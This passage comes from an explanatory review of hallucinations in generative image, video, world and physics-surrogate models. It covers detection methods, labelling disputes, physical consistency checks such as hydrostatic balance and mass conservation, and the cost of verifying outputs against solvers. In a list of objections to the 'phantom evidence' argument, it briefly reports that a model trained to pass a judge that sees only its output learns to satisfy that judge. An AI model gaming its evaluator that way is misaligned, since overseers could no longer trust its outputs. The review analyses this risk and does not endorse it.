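where v is the learned score and δ is the shift of length ρ that makes the score largest. A high H means that the size of the score changes erratically around x. Finding the exact δ would be slow, so RODS estimates it with a single gradient step. If H exceeds a threshold, RODS treats the step as risky and computes the next move from the shifted point, which is meant to steer the sample away from trouble.

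Tian and colleagues tested RODS on three generators:

- For animal faces, it flagged 7 of the 8 hallucinations among 1,080 images. With only eight cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%.
- For human faces, it flagged 29 of 40 among 1,080 images, or 72.5%. Their separate analysis of thresholds puts the rate at the same setting closer to 80%, with false alarms on just under 20% of the good images. At that rate, RODS would flag about 200 good faces to catch those 29 bad ones.
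- For hands, it flagged 169 of 175 among 900 images, at a threshold deliberately set for high sensitivity.

The threshold was 0.1 for the animal-face generator and 0.014 for the hand generator, and ρ ranged from 1 to 30 across generators. As with the variance window, these settings are hard to choose without labelled examples.

Tian and colleagues argue that false alarms do little harm because RODS tries to repair images instead of rejecting them. In their comparisons, the repair never made an image visibly worse. It fixed 26% of the hallucinated hands and raised the running time from 2.71 to 4.82 seconds. They applied it to every hand but, to save time, only between 10% and 50% of the way through the generation process. Taking smaller steps without the repair, 200 instead of 40, fixed only 19% and took 13.76 seconds.

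RODS did less well in a later test by Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, whose team includes two of the RODS researchers (*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, 2026). The better of the two versions of RODS reduced the rate of hallucinated hands from 29.3% to 25.8%, but made no difference for animal faces. On handwritten digits, both versions increased the hallucination rate, from 37.3% to 41.8% with one and 55.3% with the other. The test measured detection and repair together, so it does not show which of the two failed.

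### Extra dimensions

Sobieski and colleagues looked for a better detector. They began by adding a small random shift to the noise from which an image starts, generating the image again, and repeating this 32 times. If G is the whole generation process, x_T the starting noise and ε the shift, the instability is the total variance of the results:

I = Tr Cov[G(x_T + ε)]

On 128 generated images of hands, this method separated good images from bad ones slightly better than variance along the sampling path did. It is too slow for routine use because checking one image requires generating 32 more.

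An image can also be unstable for harmless reasons. A small shift might change the lighting or pose a lot and still produce a normal hand. Sobieski and colleagues therefore separated how far an image can move from the number of independent directions it can move in, which is called its local intrinsic dimension. A point on a sheet of paper has a local dimension of two, even though the room around it has three. For a generated hand, the directions might include pose, skin tone and lighting. A faulty model may add spurious ones, such as a direction along which the number of fingers changes.

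The model's own training error provides an estimate of this dimension. Add a little noise ε to the finished image x₀ to get x_t, ask the network to predict the noise, and measure the average squared error:

D(x₀) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t)‖²

To see why this counts dimensions, suppose all real data lie on a horizontal line in a plane. Noise moves a point vertically and horizontally. The network can detect the vertical part, because it takes the point off the line, but not the horizontal part, because the shifted point looks like another valid data point. The error is therefore the square of the horizontal noise, which averages 1, the dimension of the line. In general, each direction in which the data can vary adds 1 to the error. The result is exact only when the noise is very small and the data lie on a nearly flat surface at that scale.

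With 32 noise samples per image, this estimate separated good hands from bad ones significantly better than the other two signals did. Sobieski and colleagues connect the estimate to earlier research in which an unusually low dimension was a sign that a model had memorised an image. On this view, a high value would mean that the model has too much freedom, and a low value that it has too little.

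The comparison probably makes all the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Sobieski and colleagues chose the best noise level for the dimension estimate and the best window for the path variance on the same images of hands they used to score the detectors. The dimension estimate's performance varied widely across the noise levels they tried.

Estimating the dimension adds a moderate amount of computation. The paper's sampler runs the network once per step for 40 steps. The estimate adds 32 runs, whereas regenerating the image 32 times would add 1,280.

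Experiments by Sobieski and colleagues also show that the signal may fail when backgrounds vary, because a high dimension can mean either an extra finger on a plain background or a normal hand in front of an intricate pattern. This is a problem for general-purpose generators, though it matters little for one that produces only hands on white backgrounds. When the researchers tested a dimension-based repair method on Stable Diffusion XL, a large text-to-image model, it reduced the rate of hallucinated hands from 77.1% to 53.1% over 64 images. However, they found no single setting that worked for every kind of hallucination they examined and had to tune it case by case. A single detection threshold would probably have the same problem.

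All three kinds of detector depend on the model's output being unstable or unusually free to vary. Like repeated sampling in text, they miss errors that the model produces smoothly and consistently. The glasses that a model wrongly added to a blurred face are probably one such error, and catching it requires comparing the output with the measurements.

### Who decides what is a hallucination

A detector's score is reliable only if the outputs it is tested on are labelled correctly. For the one-dimensional data, Aithal and colleagues know the true distribution, and count any number more than six standard deviations from a centre as hallucinated. For the shapes, they count an image as hallucinated if it repeats a shape. Photographs have no such rule, so people have to judge them.

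The judges disagree a lot. Sobieski and colleagues used the same trained networks as Tian and colleagues, with the same 40-step sampler, but reported far more hallucinations:

| Generator | Hallucinated according to Tian and colleagues | Hallucinated according to Sobieski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 19.4% | 29.3% |
| Human faces | 3.7% | 8.2% |
| Animal faces | 0.7% | 6.9% |

Chance cannot explain the tenfold difference for animal faces, even though the two teams drew different random samples. By the stricter standard, about 75 of the 1,080 animal faces in the RODS test would count as hallucinated, instead of 8. We can't tell from the published score how many of the other 67 faces RODS would have flagged.

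The labelling procedures also differed. Tian and colleagues had two lab members label each image independently, then resolve disagreements by discussion. For hands, they recorded several kinds of defect, including abnormal palms and multiple hands, whereas Aithal and colleagues counted only fingers. Sobieski and colleagues had two machine learning researchers look at 128 real images from each dataset before labelling, because some real hands are in odd positions that look like errors. They report that the two researchers still often disagreed.

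Sobieski and colleagues' comparison of repair methods has a further weakness. Annotators saw the methods' outputs side by side without names, but each method always appeared in the same position, so an annotator could have noticed that one position usually held the better picture. The researchers' own method did best, cutting hallucinated hands from 29.3% to 9.0%. The layout alone is unlikely to explain an effect that large, but shuffling the positions would have removed this possible source of bias.

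Bhosale and colleagues avoid human judgement by using images that a program can check. They built two datasets, Cards with 94,000 images and ChessImages with 190,000, in which fixed rules determine whether an image shows a valid arrangement. Their programs check 100 images in about 2.5 seconds, while people need about 12 minutes to check 100 hands of cards. Cards has about 10⁵ valid arrangements and ChessImages has at least 10⁴⁴. A training set could contain only a tiny fraction of the chess arrangements, so a model must learn the rules to produce valid ones reliably.

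They designed these datasets to measure how often a model hallucinates, and used them to test a training method that makes the learned score less smooth. The method reduced hallucinations by up to about 25%. The datasets would also be a good test for detectors, since every team would get the same labels. But a validator finds only the violations that someone has written a rule for, and a good result on chess diagrams may not carry over to photographs, where errors can vary much more.

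For handwritten digits, Bhosale and colleagues use a classifier's score to label images as hallucinated or not. This is fast, but a detector tested against these labels scores higher when it agrees with the classifier, even where the classifier is wrong. Tests of text detectors have the same problem when a language model supplies the labels.

### World models

For world models, a simulator can supply labels without people or hand-written rules. World models are themselves learned simulators, which predict what a robot or game player will see after each action. A control program can try out actions in a world model before taking them in reality, so a hallucination can lead directly to a bad decision.

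In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking figures and Atari games. An encoder compresses each video frame into a block of numbers called a latent. A dynamics model, which resembles a diffusion model, then refines noise into the next latent, given the previous frames and the chosen action. A decoder turns that latent into a picture.

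Hansen and Wang describe a different kind of hallucination for each stage. The encoder and decoder may replace an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from the training data. The dynamics model may ignore the action and show a plausible future that the player did not choose. Over many steps, the prediction may depart from what is physically possible, for example when the ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point. They propose three signals, none of which needs labels or extra training:

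- **Round-trip residual.** Decode the predicted latent ẑ into a picture, encode the picture again, and measure the difference: u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖. A latent that does not correspond to a familiar kind of picture should change on the way.
- **Flow instability.** Measure how much the predicted clean latent moves between successive refinement steps, averaged over the second half of them. This is close to the path variance of Aithal and colleagues, and it too uses predictions that the model makes anyway.
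- **Variance between seeds.** Predict the same next frame several times from different random noise and measure how much the results differ. This is the counterpart of asking a language model the same question repeatedly, and its cost grows with the number of repeats.

The residual could miss a hallucination in which the model replaces an unfamiliar maze with a familiar one, because the wrong maze may come through the round trip unchanged. In practice, though, the residual was higher on unfamiliar scenes. After the correction described below, it averaged 1.3 on ten tasks from the training data and 3.9 on ten unseen ones.

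All three signals also rise when a lot is happening on the screen, whether or not the prediction is wrong. Hansen and Wang correct for this by dividing each signal by m, the typical change in the latent from one frame to the next:

u_norm = u / m

They tested the corrected signals on 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. For each sequence, they measured how much better the model predicted the simulator's frames than repeating the last frame would. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with this measure, so higher signals went with worse predictions.

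They also calculated how well each signal identified the tasks the model failed. They labelled a task "scene divergent" if the model did no better than repeating the last frame, and "action ignored" if giving the model the wrong actions multiplied its error by 1.1 or less. The table shows the AUROC for each.

| Signal | Action ignored | Scene divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual, corrected | 0.887 | 0.919 |
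| Flow instability, corrected | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variance between seeds, corrected | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Flow instability, uncorrected | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Scene motion m alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.814 | 0.731 |

The last column is weaker evidence than it appears, because scene motion alone scored 0.927, which is higher than the residual and nearly as high as the other two signals. This is probably because repeating the last frame is very hard to beat when little moves, so tasks with little motion tend to get the "scene divergent" label. Dividing by m also makes every signal larger on those tasks. The correction may therefore improve the scores partly by adding scene motion, which already predicts the label, to each signal. It may raise the correlation of 0.80 in the same way. The results for ignored actions are more convincing, because there the corrected signals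 clearly beat scene motion.

These AUROC figures compare whole tasks, so they show only that the signals can identify games the model handles badly. A robot would need a warning at the moment a prediction goes wrong. The error measure is also crude because it compares pixels. The ball in Pong covers very few pixels, so a prediction in which the ball jumps across the screen could still score well.

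Hansen and Wang tested the residual more practically by using it to decide what new data to collect. On each of the ten unseen tasks, they gathered 50 sequences of actions for which the model predicted high residuals, and trained the model further on the results. A controller using the updated model scored an average of 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.228 when the new data came from 50 sequences of random actions instead, and 0.362 when it came from 50 sequences by expert controllers. Each score rests on only three attempts per task, but the improvement over random actions suggests that the residual points to situations the model has not learned.

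They conclude that hallucination in world models comes mainly from gaps in the training data. The evidence is mixed. Giving every task equal weight in further training improved predictions, which fits this conclusion. But nearest-neighbour distance, the most direct measure of such gaps in the table, was the worst predictor of divergent scenes.

Hansen and Wang say it is still unknown whether their findings hold for models with billions of parameters, or for real robots with noisy sensors and a partial view of their surroundings. Real robots would also lack the simulator that supplied the correct frames. The test needed simulators fast enough to run thousands of times, and the solvers that surrogates replace in physics and engineering are often too slow for that.

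## Why are generated physical results harder to check than text or pictures?

A generated pressure field or weather map is often harder to check than generated text or pictures. A reader can look up the claims in a biography or count the fingers on a generated hand, but the faults in a physical result may be invisible even to an expert, and there may be no correct version to compare it with. The result may also leave out quantities needed to test it against a physical law. If it is meant to show only one possible outcome, no single observation can prove it wrong.

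### Faults that do not show

Engineers usually view a generated flow field as a coloured map. If 10 kg of air enters a duct every second and a surrogate model predicts that only 9.7 kg leaves, the map can look normal even though 3% of the air is missing. Santosh Kini of the simulation-software company Keysight, interviewed about such errors in *Catching Your AI's Hallucination* (Wong, 2026), points out that an AI model may have no built-in check that inflow equals outflow. It returns a statistically likely result, which may not be physically correct.

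Weather maps can hide a similar fault. Air is normally close to hydrostatic balance, in which the upward push from the pressure difference across a layer supports the layer's weight. This fixes the thickness of the layer:

Δz = (R · T / g) · ln(p₁ / p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at the bottom and top of the layer, R is the gas constant for dry air, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and T is the layer's average temperature with a small adjustment for moisture. Between 850 and 500 hectopascals (hPa), roughly 1.5 to 5.5 km above sea level, each degree of warming thickens the layer by about 15.5 metres. A layer at 270 kelvin must therefore be about 4,190 metres thick. If a generated map shows that layer as 4,100 metres thick, the thickness matches a temperature about 6 degrees colder than the one on the map. But the height of the 500 hPa surface varies by more than 1,000 metres around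 the globe, so people are unlikely to notice a 90-metre error by eye. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026), a framework for testing AI weather models, gives another example of contradictory fields, in which a deep low-pressure system lacks the winds that should circulate around it.

Experience helps somewhat. Krystian Link of the software reseller Rand Simulation told Wong that people who used simulation tools before AI know what to expect and catch hallucinations more easily. Kini suggests comparing predictions with standard benchmark cases and distrusting results that differ greatly between very similar inputs. The second test finds only errors that change sharply between similar inputs, so a surrogate that loses 3% of the air in every duct would pass. Link and Kini work for companies that sell simulation software, and they offer advice from experience without measuring how many errors it catches.

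### Nothing to look up

A newly designed wing has no published air flow to compare with a generated one, and benchmark cases cover known shapes and conditions. Kini warns that a model trained only on smooth flow is unreliable for turbulent flow, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence of accuracy on a design outside the training range. But engineers often use generative models to find unfamiliar designs, and there a surprising result may be an error or a discovery, as Rathkopf argues of science in general.

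An engineer can create the missing reference by running a solver. Kini recommends this, either for every prediction or as spot checks, though it uses up some of the time that the surrogate was meant to save.

### Outputs that leave out what a law needs

*Watching Physics* (Holthusen, Linka and Kuhl, 2026) compares videos from OpenAI's video generator Sora with finite element simulations, which divide an object into small pieces and solve the equations of mechanics for each. The videos show a rubber block under compression, a drinks can being crushed and a beating heart.

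For the rubber block, they measured the strain (local stretching or squashing) by tracking the surface from frame to frame. The measured strain agreed well with the simulation early in the compression. Later, the surface texture changed in ways that did not follow the material, and the tracking failed.

The can folded believably, but the video did not show the stress inside the metal or how much of the bending was permanent. Those quantities determine how a can collapses, so nobody could check from the video alone whether the collapse obeyed the laws of mechanics. The heart's motion likewise depends on things the video did not show, namely the direction of its muscle fibres and the force they generate. Its large blood vessels were also the wrong shape, which an anatomist could see. These exploratory comparisons illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is.

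Even researchers who set out to test physical balances may lack the data they need. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) reports that its researchers had to simplify their physical description of a storm because of the data available, and that the balances they tested are not a complete check.

### SEEDS

The weather model SEEDS is hard to check for several of these reasons. Forecasters run a simulation repeatedly with slightly different starting conditions to see how much the results vary. Each run takes so much computing that weather centres can do only 10 to 50 per forecast. Estimating the probability of a 1-in-100 event to within about 10% of its value would take 10,000 runs. Li, Carver and colleagues built SEEDS to generate the extra forecasts with less computing (*Generative emulation of weather forecast ensembles with diffusion models*,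 2024).

SEEDS takes two forecasts at random from the 31 in the US operational ensemble, and its diffusion model uses them as a guide to generate new maps. The model learned how the members of an ensemble relate to each other from 20 years of past forecasts, with five members each. It generates hundreds of maps in about three minutes on a cluster of AI chips. Each map divides the globe into cells about 2 degrees wide and gives eight quantities for every cell.

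Li, Carver and colleagues checked whether the maps were coherent. In eight generated maps of Europe during the July 2022 heatwave, they found a realistic trough of low pressure west of Portugal, with sea-level pressure and conditions higher up varying together as they should. A simpler statistical model that treated each location separately did not reproduce these patterns. The researchers also measured how much the fields varied at each length scale, from continents down to the smallest features on the grid. For most quantities, SEEDS differed from the operational ensemble by about as much as that ensemble differed from a reconstruction of the real weather.

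In a third check, researchers generated 16,384 forecasts for Lisbon a week ahead and looked at temperature and water vapour together. None of the 31 operational forecasts predicted a temperature as high as the one observed, while the generated forecasts covered the event much better.

These checks would reveal widespread incoherence, but they could easily miss a single map in which height and temperature are inconsistent over the Alps. Li, Carver and colleagues acknowledge in a section titled "Hallucination or in-filling?" that their checks cannot rule out hallucinations in individual maps.

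Having only eight quantities also makes many tests impossible. To test hydrostatic balance between 850 and 500 hPa, a checker needs the heights of both surfaces and the temperature between them, but SEEDS gives height only at 500 hPa, and temperature only at 850 hPa and near the ground. A checker could estimate the rest by assuming how temperature falls with height, but this would catch only large contradictions. Testing whether air is conserved would require winds at many heights and frequent time steps. SEEDS gives winds at a single level, and it uses a separate network for each forecast length, so its maps for day 7 and day 10 do not form one continuous history.

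Other generative models have fewer gaps in their output. GenCast, the model in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, gives six atmospheric quantities at 13 pressure levels every 12 hours, so its results can be tested in many more ways.

Rathkopf argues that SEEDS could produce physically impossible maps, but does not claim that it does. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026) reports that, in forecasts of up to ten days, AI models that make a single forecast instead of an ensemble keep the layer from 850 to 500 hPa at least as close to hydrostatic balance as a standard reconstruction of past weather does. That makes large imbalances in SEEDS less likely, but SEEDS works differently from these models and could have other faults.

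The ensemble format gives the least protection against a few bad maps when the event is rare, and SEEDS was built to forecast rare events. If ten of 512 maps wrongly showed extreme heat, they would raise its estimated probability by about 2 percentage points. This hardly matters when the true probability is 30%. But if the true probability is 1%, only about five maps should show extreme heat, and ten false ones would triple the estimate.

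Li, Carver and colleagues compared forecasts made on 349 days in 2022 with what happened. For weather at least three standard deviations from normal, SEEDS gave slightly better probabilities than the full operational ensemble and far better ones than the two forecasts it started from. Hallucinated extremes were evidently too rare to spoil the probabilities. But those probabilities come from all 512 maps, and someone who plans a ship's route using only one map could still be misled by a hallucinated extreme in it.

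### Videos that look right

Two 2026 studies of video generators measured the gap between how plausible the videos look and how correct their physics is. In *PhysicsLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) tested four generators on robot scenes, giving each an opening frame and a written description. In 30 of the 110 prompts, the description stated a property that the frame did not show, such as tea as thick as molasses in an ordinary teapot. These prompts produced 119 of the study's 439 videos. People rated from 1 to 4 how plausible the physics looked and how well the outcome matched the stated property. The table counts ratings of 3 and 4 as success.

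| | Followed the property | Ignored the property |
|---|---|---|
| Looked plausible | 13 | 34 |
| Looked implausible | 15 | 57 |

Of the 47 plausible videos, 34 (72%) ignored the property. In one generator's video, tea as thick as molasses poured like water, yet the video received the top rating for plausibility. Conversely, another video correctly showed an extremely heavy tape dispenser staying in place, but the robot's hand passed through it.

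One generator, MAGI, accounts for 21 of the 34. Its robots often barely moved, so raters had little to object to. Among the other three generators, half of the plausible videos ignored the property. Tea that pours like water breaks no physical law, so some of these videos failed to follow instructions without getting the physics wrong. The distinction matters little to an engineer, since a simulation of the wrong fluid is useless even if it obeys every law.

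Automated judges were particularly poor at checking whether a video followed the stated property. On these videos, one of the best models at judging plausibility had an AUROC of 0.76 for plausibility but only 0.57 for whether a video followed the property.

*PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) measured physical parameters directly from generated scenes. The researchers asked three open generators for simple scenes, such as a falling or bouncing ball, while varying one of six parameters, such as the strength of gravity. They then tracked the object, fitted the relevant law of motion and calculated the parameter from the fit. The method recovered the correct values almost exactly in 203 measurements from simulator videos.

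The generators did much worse. CogVideoX produced gravity of about 11.4 m/s² with one random seed and 7.1 m/s² with another, regardless of which value between 5 and 15 m/s² was requested. At 7.1 m/s², a ball takes 0.53 seconds to fall one metre, compared with 0.45 seconds under Earth's gravity, a difference of about two frames in a video with 24 frames per second. Kini's comparison of similar inputs would not reveal this failure, because with a fixed seed the ball falls in nearly the same way every time.

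CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter also made balls bounce back almost to the height they fell from, whatever bounciness was requested. The third generator, LTX-Video, often did not make the ball fall at all.

The study has important limits. Only 152 of 1,070 videos showed motion that fitted the law well enough to measure. Khanbayov and Kurban had enough data to examine eight combinations of generator and parameter, and the seed clearly determined the result in five of them. They tested older generators on plain synthetic scenes, which probably looked unlike the training videos.

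*PhysWeep* also provides weaker evidence that the videos look convincing than that their physics is wrong, because no people rated the clips. An automated judge gave each generator a low average score, between 1.26 and 2.20 out of 5, but its scores were almost unrelated to how well the motion fitted a physical law. It gave 5 to a clip whose moving object dissolved into noise, and 1 to a clip of a clean fall.

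### How much evidence is a convincing appearance?

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, argue that generative models weaken the link between looking convincing and being true throughout science. Let T mean that a result is true and C that it looks convincing. Seeing that a result looks convincing multiplies the odds that it is true by the likelihood ratio

Λ = P(C | T) / P(C | not T).

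Λ is the rate at which true results look convincing divided by the rate at which false ones do. True results usually look convincing, so Λ depends mainly on the rate for false ones. Making a false result convincing used to take skill and effort, which kept that rate low and Λ high. A model trained to produce plausible outputs can do it easily, which pushes Λ towards 1, where a convincing appearance is no evidence that a result is true.

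Kamitani and Shirakawa's main example is the reconstruction of pictures from the brain activity of people looking at them. A diffusion model can produce a realistic picture even when the brain data contribute almost nothing. Suppose that 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic. The ratio of these rates, Λ, is 1.06, so a realistic look should raise a 50% estimate that a reconstruction is genuine only to 51%. A better test is whether the reconstruction can be matched to the right picture among 100 candidates. If 90% of genuine reconstructions and 1% of spurious ones pass, Λ is 90 and passing raises the estimate from 50% to 99%. All these percentages are illustrative. Kamitani and Shirakawa disclose that the example comes from their own earlier research.

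"Phantom evidence" measures how much an observer overestimates Λ. An observer may see a detailed picture as one success among N possibilities, so the chance of getting it by luck seems to be 1/N. If false results actually look convincing with probability 1/k, the observer has overestimated Λ by a factor of N/k, and the phantom evidence is log(N/k). For example, if N is a million and k is 50, the factor is 20,000. Higher resolution makes the overestimate worse because it increases N without increasing k.

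Choosing the best of several attempts also weakens the evidence. With k = 50, a single attempt at a false result looks convincing 2% of the time. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one looks convincing is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

The *PhysicsLENS* counts give a rough estimate of Λ for generated video. Of the 28 videos that followed the stated property, 46% looked plausible, compared with 37% of the 91 that did not follow it, so Λ is about 1.2. Without MAGI, it rises to about 2.2. A plausible look is therefore some evidence that a video follows the property, but not much. The samples are small, and both estimates of Λ could change considerably with more videos.

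Kamitani and Shirakawa answer several objections:

- **AI detectors will catch the fakes.** A detector can at best show that a model produced a result, which leaves open whether the result is true.
- **Better models will make convincing results true.** They reply that this happens only if training rewards truth. If it rewards passing a judge that sees only the output, the model learns to satisfy the judge.
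- **The prior probability of a claim matters more.** They agree that it matters, but a flood of false results would lower that probability as well.
- **This is ordinary Bayesian reasoning.** They accept that the mathematics is not new, and say their contribution is to identify which term generative models change.
- **Competent researchers already measure how often a result arises by chance.** They want this to become standard, but warn that the test must repeat the whole procedure, including any selection of the best result.

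The reply about better models is convincing for video generators, but it applies less to surrogates. A surrogate learns from a solver's results, so its training does reward agreement with the physics, at least for cases similar to its training data.

They propose measuring the denominator with negative controls, cases in which the result is known to be false. An engineering team could mix flow fields that break a conservation law into a set of correct ones and count how many of the flawed fields its experts accept, which would show how reliable the experts' approval is.

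### Where physics is easier to check

Physical results also have advantages over text, because they must obey known laws. Conservation of mass, for example, applies to every duct, even one that has never been built, so a program can test a generated flow without a reference answer if the output contains the necessary quantities. No equation can test a biography this way. Developers can also build a law into a model. *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance* (2025) reports that doing so improved an AI weather model's height forecasts from about day 7 onward.

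Trusted solvers also make some physical results easier to check than text. A solver can calculate the flow around a new wing, whereas no program can work out someone's date of birth from first principles. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that their argument weakens where independent checks are easy, as with predictions of fresh data and experiments with criteria fixed in advance.

Weather forecasters can check their predictions against new data every day. Rathkopf argues that being able to wait two weeks and check the temperature is not enough reason to trust SEEDS. He says scientists also need grounds for trusting a model before the test, and that past success is a guide only if future conditions resemble those in which the model was tested. A forecast is also useful only before the weather arrives. Still, hundreds of scored forecasts a year are far better evidence than a convincing map. A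 new bridge or aircraft part has no such record, and engineers need to find its faults before anyone builds it.

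## When does checking by full simulation cancel the speed of generation?

A surrogate saves time only if engineers do not run the solver on most of its outputs. Suppose that generating an output takes time g, that a full simulation of the same case takes time s, and that an engineer checks a fraction f of the outputs by full simulation. The average time per output is then g + f·s, so the speed-up over using the solver for everything is

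speed-up = s / (g + f·s).

Even if generation took no time, the speed-up could not exceed 1/f. The table shows results for a g of one second and an s of one hour.

| Share checked | Average time per output | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 s | 3,600 |
| 1% | 37 s | 97 |
| 5% | 181 s | 20 |
| 20% | 721 s | 5 |
| 100% | 3,601 s | just under 1 |

Checking every output by full simulation is slightly slower than never using the surrogate. When 5% of outputs are checked, the solver accounts for 180 of the 181 seconds, so making the surrogate a thousand times faster would raise the speed-up only from 19.9 to 20.0.

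Checking an output by full simulation also makes the output redundant. Once the solver has computed the flow around a wing, the engineer will use that result, whether or not the surrogate's was right. The comparison is useful only as evidence of how accurate the surrogate's unchecked outputs are.

### Published timings

In *PhysicsGen*, Spitznagel, Vaillant and Keuper timed generative models on three physical tasks: predicting how noise spreads through a city, how a lens distorts a photograph of a face, and where a bouncing ball will be a moment later. The table compares the solver with a diffusion model and a GAN (generative adversarial network), which produces an image in a single pass.

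| Task | Solver | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| City noise | 205 s | 0.00014 s | 4.0 s |
| Lens distortion | 0.15 s | 0.00012 s | 4.0 s |
| Bouncing ball | 3.8 s | about 0.00014 s | about 4.0 s |

The diffusion model is about 51 times as fast as the solver for noise, but 26 times slower for lens distortion, where the solver only has to evaluate a short formula. It is slightly slower for the ball. So in two of the three tasks, the model saves no time even without checks.

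For city noise, checking 5% of the outputs by full simulation would limit the speed-up over simulation to 20 times for the GAN and 14 times for the diffusion model. The GAN generates an image about 29,000 times faster than the diffusion model, but with checking included, the whole process is only 1.4 times faster.

Spitznagel and colleagues mention speed-ups of up to 20,000, but their timings for city noise imply about 1.5 million for the GAN. If 5% of the outputs are checked by full simulation, either figure gives an overall speed-up of about 20. They also warn that the comparison is unfair to the solvers, because nobody had optimised the simulation code for the GPUs that ran the networks.

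The noise maps need checking because they reproduced the look of reflected sound but not its loudness. In places out of sight of the source, the GAN's error was 31% and the diffusion model's was 80% on a measure that penalises false noise in quiet areas.

Published speed-ups also depend on which solver the researchers chose for comparison. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) reports an attempt to reproduce results from ten articles on fluid-related equations using stronger solvers. In seven of the ten, the stronger solver beat the machine-learning method. *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024) reviews 76 papers that reported improvements over standard solvers and finds that 59 used a weak baseline. Some of these compared methods at different levels of accuracy, and others used a solver well short of the state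 of the art. Both works concern machine-learning surrogates in general, so they do not show how generative models would compare. The s in the formula should be the time of the fastest solver that is accurate enough for the task.

Some reported speed-ups are measured against another generative model rather than a solver. *Learning Turbulent Flows with Generative Models* (Oommen, Khodakarami and colleagues, 2025) reports that a surrogate forecasts turbulence 114 times faster than a diffusion model, which took 228 seconds, so the surrogate took about two. If a direct simulation took an hour and an engineer used it to check 5% of the forecasts, the speed-up over direct simulation would be 8.8 for the diffusion model and 19.8 for the surrogate. With checking included, the surrogate would be about 2.2 times faster than the diffusion model.

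### What spot checks can establish

Suppose an engineer picks 300 outputs at random, simulates each case and finds no failures. If 1% of all outputs were bad, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, n checks without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. If three of the 300 outputs had failed, the limit would be about 2.6%.

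The number of spot checks needed to measure a surrogate's failure rate does not grow with the number of outputs. With the one-second generator and the one-hour solver, 300 checks leave a speed-up of 33 on a batch of 10,000 outputs and about 1,700 on a batch of a million. Spot checks therefore take little computing time per output when people will use the surrogate many times.

However, checking a sample does not show that any particular unchecked output is correct. With a failure rate just under 1%, a batch of 10,000 could contain nearly 100 bad outputs, and the engineer would not know which ones. This may be acceptable if the engineer only wants an average over the batch, but not if they will build one of the designs.

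The limit also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the sample. Random checks on wings at low speed are weak evidence about wings near the speed of sound. Selecting the best outputs causes a similar problem. If one output in 100 greatly overstates a wing's lift, a designer who ranks 10,000 wings by predicted lift will probably find many of those errors near the top. The designer should therefore simulate the top candidates. Simulating the top ten takes ten hours and leaves a speed-up of about 780, though the designer could still miss a good wing that the surrogate undervalued.

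### Sending only suspicious outputs to the solver

A screen, such as a test of whether a flow conserves mass, can pick out the outputs most likely to be wrong, so that only those go to the solver. Suppose 5% of outputs are bad, and a screen that takes one second catches 90% of the bad ones but wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, it flags 45 of the 50 bad ones and 95 of the 950 good ones, so 140 go to the solver. Of the 860 that pass, five are bad, or about 0.6%.

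If c is the cost of the screen and r is the share it flags, then

speed-up = s / (g + c + r·s) = 3,600 / (1 + 1 + 0.14 × 3,600) ≈ 7.

Simulating a random 14% of outputs would take almost the same time, but about 5% of the unchecked outputs would still be bad.

False alarms take up most of the simulation time, since 95 of the 140 simulations are run on good outputs. If the screen wrongly flagged 1% of good outputs instead of 10%, the speed-up would rise to 18. If it caught 99% of bad outputs instead of 90%, the speed-up would barely change, but the share of bad outputs among those it passes would fall to about 0.06%.

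Few of the detectors tested on text or images are as good as this hypothetical screen. If its scores followed bell curves, its AUROC would be about 0.965. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's best probes have an AUROC of 0.91. Under the same assumption, a screen at that level would flag about 27% of good outputs in order to catch 90% of bad ones. The solver would then run on 30% of all outputs, and the speed-up would fall to 3.3.

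### When the generator replaces a search

The limit of 1/f applies when the surrogate predicts the same result that the solver computes. Many generative models in engineering instead generate a design that would otherwise have to be found by a search with many solver runs. Checking one design then takes far less time than the search would have taken.

Topology optimisation is a well-studied example. An engineer specifies a block of space, the loads, the supports and the amount of material. A program then works out where the material should go to make the structure as stiff as possible, which means minimising its compliance. It simulates the structure, moves some material to where it adds more stiffness, and repeats.

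Suppose that a search needs N solver runs, each taking time s, and that a share p of the generated designs is valid. Generating and checking one design takes g + s, so the average time per valid design is (g + s)/p. The speed-up is

N·s·p / (g + s),

which is close to N·p if generation is much faster than one solver run. With N = 100 and p = 0.5, an engineer could check every design and still work nearly 50 times faster.

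In *OAT3D*, Chen, Thiamchaiboonthawee and colleagues (2026) measured these computing times for a generative model of three-dimensional structures. The table gives averages over 2,000 test problems. Its last column shows how much higher the compliance was than with direct optimisation, excluding failed designs.

| Procedure | Solver evaluations | Time | Speed-up | Failed | Extra compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
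| Direct optimisation | 124 | 54.9 s | 1 | – | – |
| One design, unchecked | 0 | 1.2 s | 44.9 | 42.4% | 32% |
| One design, checked | 1 | 2.9 s | 19.0 | 42.4% | 32% |
| Better of two | 2 | 5.8 s | 9.5 | 34.8% | 31% |
| Better of two, then 10 optimiser steps | 12 | 15.0 s | 3.65 | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Better of two, then 15 optimiser steps | 17 | 19.2 s | 2.86 | 3.4% | 1.2% |

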